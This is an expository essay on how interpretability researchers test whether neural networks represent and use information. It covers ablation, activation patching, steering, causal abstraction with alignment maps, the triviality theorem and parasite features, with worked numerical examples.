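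Jiang then removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, one probe direction at a time. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by no more than 4%. But on the bracket task, removing random subspaces of 100 dimensions reduced it by between 31% and 64%. Without the comparison to random subspaces, damage from removing most of a layer could be mistaken for evidence that the model used the property.

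Large losses can be misleading as well. After the removal, an LSTM, an older type of sequence model, lost about 97% of its above-chance accuracy, but a new linear probe could still read parity from it correctly 86% of the time. Most of the information was still available to a linear probe, so the LSTM may have lost the particular format that it reads, or something else that it needs. The damage was specific, because removing random subspaces didn't reduce the LSTM's accuracy.

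In one training run of Mamba, a newer sequence model, removing 23 directions from the final layer left a linear probe at 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the parity task. It presumably relied on a nonlinear trace that the probes could not detect. Harding points out that linear concept removal treats only linear probes as plausible proxies, so it can't establish that a property is completely gone.

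Linear removal can also violate the control condition. Suppose one probe predicts whether a noun is singular from the first entry of an activation, and another predicts tense from the sum of the first two entries. Setting the first entry to zero changes the input to both probes. Harding adds that the method removes more than the criterion requires, since the ablate condition requires only that probes become less certain, while removal aims to reduce them to chance. A smaller change might affect Z enough while disturbing other information less. Researchers can also probe for other properties before and after an intervention, and compare the changes with those from random interventions of the same size. If two properties are so entangled that no intervention separates them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

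### Backup pathways and unnatural activations

A network may have several routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own. If the next layer in the two-number example output the sign of the sum of both entries, setting either one to zero would leave the answer unchanged, although the layer reads both. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved it. Researchers can rerun a computation from the same starting point, so they can remove each route separately and then both together.

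Some backup routes are inactive until the main one fails, so they can hide the effect of an ablation even though they contributed nothing to the normal run. Harding suggests examining the next layer's prediction as well as the final output, because later layers may cancel the intervention's effect before it reaches the output.

An intervention can also create an activation that the network never normally produces. Setting an entry to zero does this in the example, where Z is always 1 or −1. The network might then fail because the input to its next layer is strange, rather than because it lacks information about Z. Patching reduces this risk by using values from real runs, but it can still combine them in unusual ways. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the vectors for two words in a movie review processed by Pythia-410m. At two layers, this mixture of two ordinary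 runs changed the output about 20% more than replacing the whole review did.

One response is to restrict the intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes a method that learns how to change an activation while limiting how far it departs from the network's usual activations.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a single direction can make a model behave as if a property had changed, but through a pathway that the model wasn't using. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion.

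Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer (h₁, h₂, h₃) holds (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only the third entry carries x to the output. The first entry is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has a weight of 0 in the output. The second entry is dormant, because changing it would change the output but it is always 0.

Now take a run with x = 1 and patch in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5.

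1. The hidden layers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. Their projections onto the direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding that difference along the direction adds 2 to each of the first two entries, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The patch succeeds perfectly without changing the third entry. It takes the difference between the runs in the disconnected entry and writes half of that difference into the dormant entry.

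Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". It relies partly on which name came first. They used training to find single directions that would change the model's answer when patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. One was in an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and another was in the residual stream, the running total to which all the model's components add their outputs.

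The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on average. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
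| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden layer can't affect its output, so a direction can easily have a large part of this kind.

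In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary partly in directions that later layers don't read, so a faithful description of that variation will often have a disconnected part. The direction (1, 1) in the two-number example has such a part. They also argue that the search in the MLP failed to find any relevant structure, because the direction it found flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues address this sort of objection in their own paper, arguing that several components may contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

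Wu and colleagues also claim that the good direction in the three-number network fails Makelov and colleagues' check. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. However, patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length changes the output to 5, so the good direction passes. The illusory direction passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden entries, and both directions reduce to that combination once their disconnected parts are removed. The example illustrates the illusion well but is too simple to test the check.

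Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a better comparison. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the activation. To a first approximation, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by (w·d)(d·Δ). If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

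This happens even in the two-number example. Changing Z from 1 to −1 gives Δ = (−2, −2), and w = (1, 0), so patching the whole activation changes the output by −2. Patching along (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between the direction the network reads and the direction in which its activations vary, changes the output by −2.41, and the perpendicular direction contributes the remaining +0.41. Although patching along (0.92, 0.38) has a larger effect, this direction doesn't isolate Z any better than the first entry does, and the patch produces the activation (−1.41, 0), which no input would produce.

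Training a direction to have as large an effect as possible encourages a larger effect than patching the whole activation would have. On one published benchmark, the trained directions typically scored two to three times as high as whole-activation patches. In tests on fourteen language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, which removed most of the excess just before the output.

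By this standard, the two directions in GPT-2 Small are very different. Patching the whole MLP layer doesn't have the effect that patching the MLP direction has, while patching the whole residual stream has most of the effect of patching the direction found there. The remaining 17 percentage points may come from the training objective. But the comparison depends on choosing the right component. In the three-number network, the illusory patch has the same effect as replacing all three entries, so comparing those two doesn't expose the illusion. It shows up only when the first two entries are replaced together, which has no effect.

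The whole component could also have zero effect because two active pathways within it cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

### Why successful steering does not show normal use

Steering can activate a dormant pathway more directly. In the three-number network, the second entry is zero for every input, so it plays no part in normal processing. Adding 1 to it still raises the output by 2, but this shows only that later layers can respond to the entry.

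The same gap appears when researchers steer a language model towards refusing a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says a successful experiment supports the claim that intervening at the chosen point in the network changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism behind ordinary refusals, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to evade refusal.

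Researchers can change a model's answer about a fact with a small edit to one layer's weights, even in layers where other tests suggest the fact isn't stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit could succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

Yetman is more optimistic about steering and cites an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at ten times its original value. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't, and identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can influence what the model says about the bridge. To show that the model normally uses the direction, researchers would need to start from its ordinary values and remove it while the model processes text in which the bridge matters.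 They would then need to find that the model handles the bridge worse but other topics as well as before.

Steering can still provide strong evidence when the response is detailed enough. When Nanda and colleagues changed one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, the network's predictions shifted almost exactly to the moves that would be legal on the new board. Later layers must therefore be able to work out legal moves from the directions that encode the board, which requires much more machinery than mentioning a bridge more often. Training would be unlikely to produce such an elaborate ability if those directions were normally dormant.

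The edits to the depth structure in Stable Diffusion fall somewhere in between. The pictures followed the edited layout in some detail, but the edits don't show how much the model relies on the structure when nobody interferes. Researchers could test this by removing everything that probes can read about depth in the early steps, checking with new probes that it is gone, and seeing whether the scenes lose their coherent layout more than they do after random removals of the same size.

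### Must use be relative to a task?

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent something, z, but doesn't say whether they are also necessary.

- **Information.** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability.** The system can make its behaviour depend on R in a way that fits this content.
- **Behaviour.** Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
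- **Role.** R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The last three conditions largely overlap with Harding's Use criterion. Yetman treats the success of a carefully chosen simple probe as enough to establish exploitability, reasoning that a network should be able to follow any clue that a child could follow. The two-number example is a counterexample, because the simplest possible probe can read the second entry but the next layer has no connection to it. The network could exploit that entry only if further training changed its weights.

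Harding's test is always relative to a task. Yetman objects that this makes representation explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If an internal state represents the street layout only for one trip, it can't provide this general explanation. Yetman therefore ties representation to z-related behaviour of all kinds.

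The difference is smaller than it first appears, because Yetman's notion of robustness also involves tasks. BERT sometimes classifies one sentence as following from another simply because the two share words. This shortcut works on many common tests but fails on tests designed to expose it. Yetman concludes that whether such behaviour is robust depends partly on the task and environment. Harding's task can also be broad. If it included every trip in Toronto, an intervention on the map would have to affect performance across the city.

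Harding's approach is useful for experiments because it requires researchers to name the inputs on which they found an effect. Yetman's objection shows why they should test more than one narrow set of inputs. If an intervention on a language model's internal information about distance impairs its answers about train journeys, its choice of nearby restaurants and its descriptions of maps, a shared representation explains more than three task-specific ones would.

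Yetman also separates use from success. A driver who holds the map upside down may use it consistently and get lost every time. Harding's test checks whether removing the information makes the output worse. It would find no use here, because taking the map away could only help. Harding has a separate criterion for misrepresentation, but this map is accurate and the driver misreads it. A better test of use would be whether the output changes as we would predict from the supposed content, for better or worse. For example, if we moved the school on the upside-down map, the driver should get lost in a different place.

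## Role in a computation, defined by causal abstraction

Moving the school on the upside-down map works as a test because we can predict where the driver should end up. Many interventions on networks lack such a prediction and show only that changing a structure changes the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this causal relevance and distinguish it from causal role, the operation a component performs. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so it is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation they mean and work out what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone.

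Causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description fits a more detailed system, makes this advice precise. Researchers write an algorithm for the task, match structures in the network to the algorithm's variables, and check whether changing a structure has the same effect as changing the matching variable. If it does, the structure plays the same role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm.

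### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. In an algorithm, the variables are the inputs, the intermediate results and the output. In a network, they are the individual entries of its input, activations and output.

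We intervene on a causal model by overriding a variable's rule and holding the variable at a value we choose. In an interchange intervention, we run the model on a source input s, record the variable's value v(s), and then run the model on a base input b while holding the variable at v(s). This procedure is called activation patching when it is applied to a neural network.

An algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of a network L if three conditions hold.

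1. Each variable X of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, Π_X. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.
2. For each group, a map π_X turns the group's values into a value of X.
3. For every intervention i on whole groups, τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In the third condition, Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ applies all the maps π_X together. Under this condition, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

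The third condition by itself guarantees that the two models agree under corresponding interventions, but as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, it doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. The groups supply that information, so a claim about a particular vehicle needs them.

### A network that compares two pairs

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. For example, two circles and two stars get "yes", as do a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, but two circles and a star with a triangle get "no". Psychologists use the task to study abstract thought because it requires comparing relations rather than objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates have not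 been shown to.

A natural algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂, and B₂ to 1 if A₃ = A₄. The output C is 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ = B₂.

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements this algorithm. Its units use the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer has four entries:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

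If the first two inputs are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the entries is 1. The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output unit combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

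The answer is "yes" if y is 0. When both pairs are the same, everything is 0. When both are different, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. When only one pair is different, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". (Text copies of the paper print the last two weights as 0.99, without minus signs. With positive weights, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. With negative weights, the network is right on all 16 binary inputs.)

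To match the network to the algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Each variable is 1 if its two entries are equal and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

We can now test the match with an interchange intervention.

1. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), so d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The output is 0.01, which means "no".
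2. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the source. Its first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. Run the base again, but hold h₃ and h₄ at the source's values, 0 and 0. The layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), the output becomes 0, and the answer flips to "yes".
4. Do the same to the algorithm. On the base input, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. Holding B₂ at its value for the source, 1, gives C = 1, which is also "yes".

Since this source gets the answer "yes" by itself, the swap might simply have copied the answer. Other sources rule this out.

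| Source of h₃ and h₄ | Source's own answer | Values swapped in | Answer for the base after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | No | 0, 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | No | 0, 1 | No |

In the second row, swapping in values from a run that ended in "no" changes the base run's answer to "yes". The two entries therefore carry the relation within the second pair, not the final answer. In the third row, the swap replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the answer stays the same because both patterns correspond to "different". The algorithm gives the same answer as the network in every row.

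The network's ordinary behaviour could not have revealed this role. On binary inputs, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so an algorithm that compared the first object with the third and the second with the fourth would give the same answers on all 16 inputs. This network can't be using that method, because its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), although the second and fourth objects match only in (1, 1, 1, 1).

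The match covers only values that some input produces. If we forced h₃ and h₄ both to be 1, their equality should mean "same". But with a matching first pair, d₂ would be 2 and the output 0.02, which means "no". No input produces these values, and constructive abstraction as Geiger and colleagues use it leaves such cases out.

### How the middle variable comes to mean "same"

Suppose that A₃ and A₄ represent the expressions on two faces, and that C represents the answer to the question. How inputs and outputs get their content is a separate problem, but once they have it, the algorithm gives B₂ content too. B₂ is 1 when the expressions match and 0 when they don't, and the algorithm answers correctly only if B₂ is right. B₂ can also be wrong, since we could hold it at 0 while both faces are smiling. Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, conclude that B₂ meets all three of Harding's criteria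 and represents whether the expressions match.

The network's entries h₃ and h₄ together inherit this content because they have the same causes and effects as B₂. The vehicle is the pair rather than either entry alone, since h₃ is 0 both when the expressions match and when they differ in one direction. The pair's content depends on its role, so if the same two inputs represented shapes, the pair would represent whether the shapes matched.

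Trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, and this makes errors hard to define. Suppose a network treats one unusual pair of faces as matching when they don't. We could write a new algorithm that is identical except that its B₂ makes an exception for this pair. The new algorithm fits the network perfectly, but under it the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the faces, we have to prefer the original algorithm, although it fits slightly less well. We might prefer it because it is simpler and so more likely to predict other cases.

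### Why trained networks need a rotation

The designers of the small network gave each variable its own neurons, but training rarely does this. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study looked for the same algorithm in a network trained on hierarchical equality and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. Rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the variables.

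A layer with two entries shows why a rotation can help. Let p be 1 if the first pair is the same and −1 if it is different, let q do the same for the second pair, and suppose that the layer holds

h = ((p − q)/√2, (p + q)/√2)

When p = 1 and q = −1, the layer is (1.41, 0). Changing only q, from −1 to 1, would make the layer (0, 1.41), so both entries would change. But rotating the layer by 45 degrees recovers (p, q), where we can replace q without changing p.

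An alignment map φ is an invertible function that generalises this rotation. It maps an activation to new coordinates and changes an interchange intervention as follows.

1. Compute φ(h(b)) for the base and φ(h(s)) for the source.
2. In the base's coordinates, replace those assigned to the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get an ordinary activation, and let the network continue from there.

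In distributed alignment search, researchers train φ on many such swaps to make the network's output match the algorithm's as often as possible. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of new swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

A rotation is a modest change of description, but other invertible maps can make a system seem to implement an algorithm that it doesn't follow in any ordinary sense. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two middle variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs is the same, and nothing else in the circuit uses it. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. We can define new variables, with B₁ equal to D₁, and B₂ equal to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This re-description is invertible, and in the new variables the circuit implements the original algorithm.

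The trick shows when we intervene to hold B₁ at 1. We have to hold D₁ at 1 and also give D₂ a new rule, which checks only whether the two items in the second pair are the same. The original circuit had no separate step for this check, so the intervention has added one. If we accept every such re-description, it's hard to see what computation a network could fail to implement.

### The triviality theorem

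Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer.

- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs could be put in a numbered list. This holds for texts and digital images.
- **Injective layers.** Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
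- **Reachable outputs.** For each layer and each possible output, some activation at that layer leads to that output.
- **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- **Success.** The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer.

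1. By the first two assumptions, the activations that inputs produce form a countable set, and each one identifies its input.
2. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each of these activations a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input.
3. Assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables. A lookup table can turn that coordinate into the variable's value.
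4. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs. The mixture determines what values the algorithm's variables have after the swap, and therefore what the algorithm's output would be.
5. By the third assumption, some activation leads the network to that output, and in fact uncountably many do. Let φ⁻¹ turn each new mixture into one of these that isn't already in use.

The network then gives the algorithm's answer after every interchange intervention. But whoever builds the map has to know these answers in advance and choose activations that produce them. The network contributes only different activations for different inputs and, for each output, some activation that produces it.

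The small equality network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because its first hidden layer is the same for (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). No map could match that layer to an algorithm that still depends on whether the first two inputs were 0s or 1s. Language models, however, almost certainly satisfy the assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly have injective layers, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training doesn't change this.

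### Perfect matches in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment maps to test whether researchers could find such a map in practice, since the theorem shows only that one exists. The simplest matched variables to groups of neurons, the second used rotations (which the researchers call linear maps), and the third used reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated nonlinear functions.

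The first tests used networks trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are no longer separately available there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

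The next experiment used Pythia language models and the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the match between model and algorithm was nearly perfect at every stage of training, and it reached 100% on models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though the match was worse after training than before.

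These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They arise because the researchers train the map on the algorithm's answers. Every swap passes through the map and its inverse, so together they can learn to do the task and push the network towards the right output. Without a swap, a random network would still give wrong answers. This is an extreme example of the problem raised in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself.

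One algorithm for the equality task was hard to match. It stores the first object in its middle variable and does all the comparing later, and its interchange accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, for every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on 1,000 swaps, it matched more than 99% of them, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it matched at most 55% of them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but that map may need to be close to a giant lookup table.

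### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers had already raised a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that on a loose enough view of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. A rock passes through a series of physical states in a minute, and if we label those states as the successive steps of a program, then on this view the rock has run it. Searle made the same point about the molecules in a wall.

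David Chalmers replied that an implementation must do more than match one sequence of events. It must have separate parts for the separate parts of the computation, and those parts must have the right causal relations, including in circumstances that never arise. Labelling a rock's states doesn't meet these conditions, because nothing guarantees that disturbing the rock would produce the states the program requires.

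Causal abstraction includes these demands, since it assigns a separate group of variables to each part of the algorithm and tests what happens under interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments. The trouble has the same source as the problem Newman found in theories of structure, which is that someone who can freely choose the relation, or here the map, can always find a match.

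Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the result. Anyone who had such a map could control the network by making it respond as the algorithm would. They propose counting any such map as implementation in a minimal sense and asking separately which implementations explain anything.

This use of the word "implementation" is reasonable, but it is too permissive for representation. Under it, a single hidden layer would represent the variables of every algorithm for its task, and a network with random weights could count as representing whether two faces match. To show what a structure represents, we need either to limit the permitted maps or to find support beyond a match between the network and an algorithm.

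### Keeping the maps linear

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof because a linear map can't contain an arbitrary lookup table. This limit also fits the widespread view that networks encode much of what they use along directions.

There is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks that take three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R mean that the objects in the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The network has to output "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its middle variables, while the other computes "Q" and "P or R". They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, so they knew which algorithm was right for each network.

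| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Nearly perfect | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
| Q and (P or R) | Nearly perfect | About 65% | Nearly perfect |

In the language models, too, interchange accuracy with linear maps rose roughly with the model's own accuracy at completing the names. But sometimes it was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task.

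Allowing only linear maps would also miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector identified the symbol and its length identified the symbol's position in the sequence, so vectors along the same line could represent one symbol at several positions. The researchers knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but a search limited to linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

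### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. It begins with a false rule of English, under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule, so no variable in the model should link the subject's gender to the verb's number.

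Suppose, however, that an activation has two entries, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. Later layers produce a plural verb if n is positive and a singular one if n is negative. All the test sentences are about one person, so n is always −1. We then apply the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

1. A sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −1), which the map turns into (−1, 0).
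2. A sentence about a woman has (1, −1), which becomes (1, −2).
3. Swapping the woman's first coordinate into the man's sentence gives (1, 0).
4. The inverse map adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives the activation (1, 1). Since n is now positive, the verb is plural.

A swap in the other direction gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular, as the false rule requires. The match is incomplete, because a swap between two sentences about women changes nothing and leaves the verb singular. The map has copied a difference from an unused entry into one that controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

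This resembles the subspace-patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in which a patch activates a normally dormant pathway. Here, though, the second pathway doesn't have to be dormant, because the model uses the number direction whenever a subject really is plural. The swap may therefore produce an activation of a kind the model often has, so checking for unnatural activations might not reveal the problem.

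In experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with one additional linear step on two coordinates. With these maps, they found a strong link from gender to verb number in Pythia-1B. This link is implausible, but they found another parasite feature in a task where the variable is plausible.

That task was adding two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add to 11, so a person would carry the one. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. If a model has a variable for carrying, swapping its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but such swaps worked with the slightly more flexible maps.

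Taken alone, this would look like the discovery of a carrying step. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it.

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that shifted the answer by ten. When the researchers applied the same method to real agreement between subjects and verbs, the two directions could line up.
- Removing both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%.
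- The researchers could use the same difference between inputs to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

The second result isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a loss. But the three results together make it unlikely that the model normally uses these directions to carry. They also show that an interchange test doesn't replace a test of use. Swapping shows that a structure can play the variable's role when we intervene through the map, while ablation helps show whether the network normally depends on that structure.

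### Limiting complexity

A more flexible policy allows nonlinear maps but prefers simple ones. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be. In both cases, nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

Comparisons can still be informative without an agreed limit on the map's complexity. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave a perfect match from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Reporting only the eight-layer result would miss this effect of training. Reporting the simplest map that works for the trained network, and the simplest that works for an untrained copy, would show how much of the match is due to what the network learned.

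This makes the map's complexity a useful control, much like training a probe on random labels. But complexity can't determine which variable a structure matches, because a parasite feature may also need only a simple map.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a strict limit on maps, more than one algorithm may pass the interchange test, so an algorithm that passes is a candidate and not necessarily the only one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the parts of a network that drive a behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

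Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If one algorithm's variable is 1 for "same" and another's is 1 for "different", the variables describe the same role in different notation. But "P and Q" and "P or R" are different conditions, and a structure that matched both equally well would have no definite content on this account.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two models share an algorithm, each model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

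One test used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six handwritten algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

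The method could spare researchers from analysing a large model if a small one works the same way. It can't show what either model represents, because two models could share an algorithm that nobody has identified. It also measures resemblance by how well a linear function maps one model's activations to the other's, so it relies on an assumption about format much like the one behind linear alignment maps.

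Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume more about the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can identify a causal abstraction without a starting hypothesis if the connections in the detailed system have a low-rank structure. This roughly means that a few underlying factors account for the connections. The paper supports the result with simulations in which the right answer is known. For a network that does arithmetic, it analyzes the abstractions the method found only qualitatively.

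### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Two algorithms that fit every test so far can still give different answers in new cases, so researchers can also use new cases to choose between them. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good computational explanation should predict what a system will do beyond the inputs used to find the match. If a child uses the algorithm described above to solve the equality task with shapes and faces, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the middle variable represented sameness only within a limited domain.

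The same reasoning applies to language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in models and then used those variables to predict how the models would behave on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The model's answers tended to be right when it had fitted the new input into its existing algorithm, so the variables helped to predict success where other methods could do poorly.

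Sutter and colleagues applied a test of this kind to their own perfect matches. In the main experiment, the sentences used to train the maps differed from those used to test them, but the two sets could contain the same names. When they used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the Pythia model with random weights. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. Evidently, the trained model could track who gives to whom in a way that didn't depend on the particular names, while the map for the random model had relied on the names in its training sentences.

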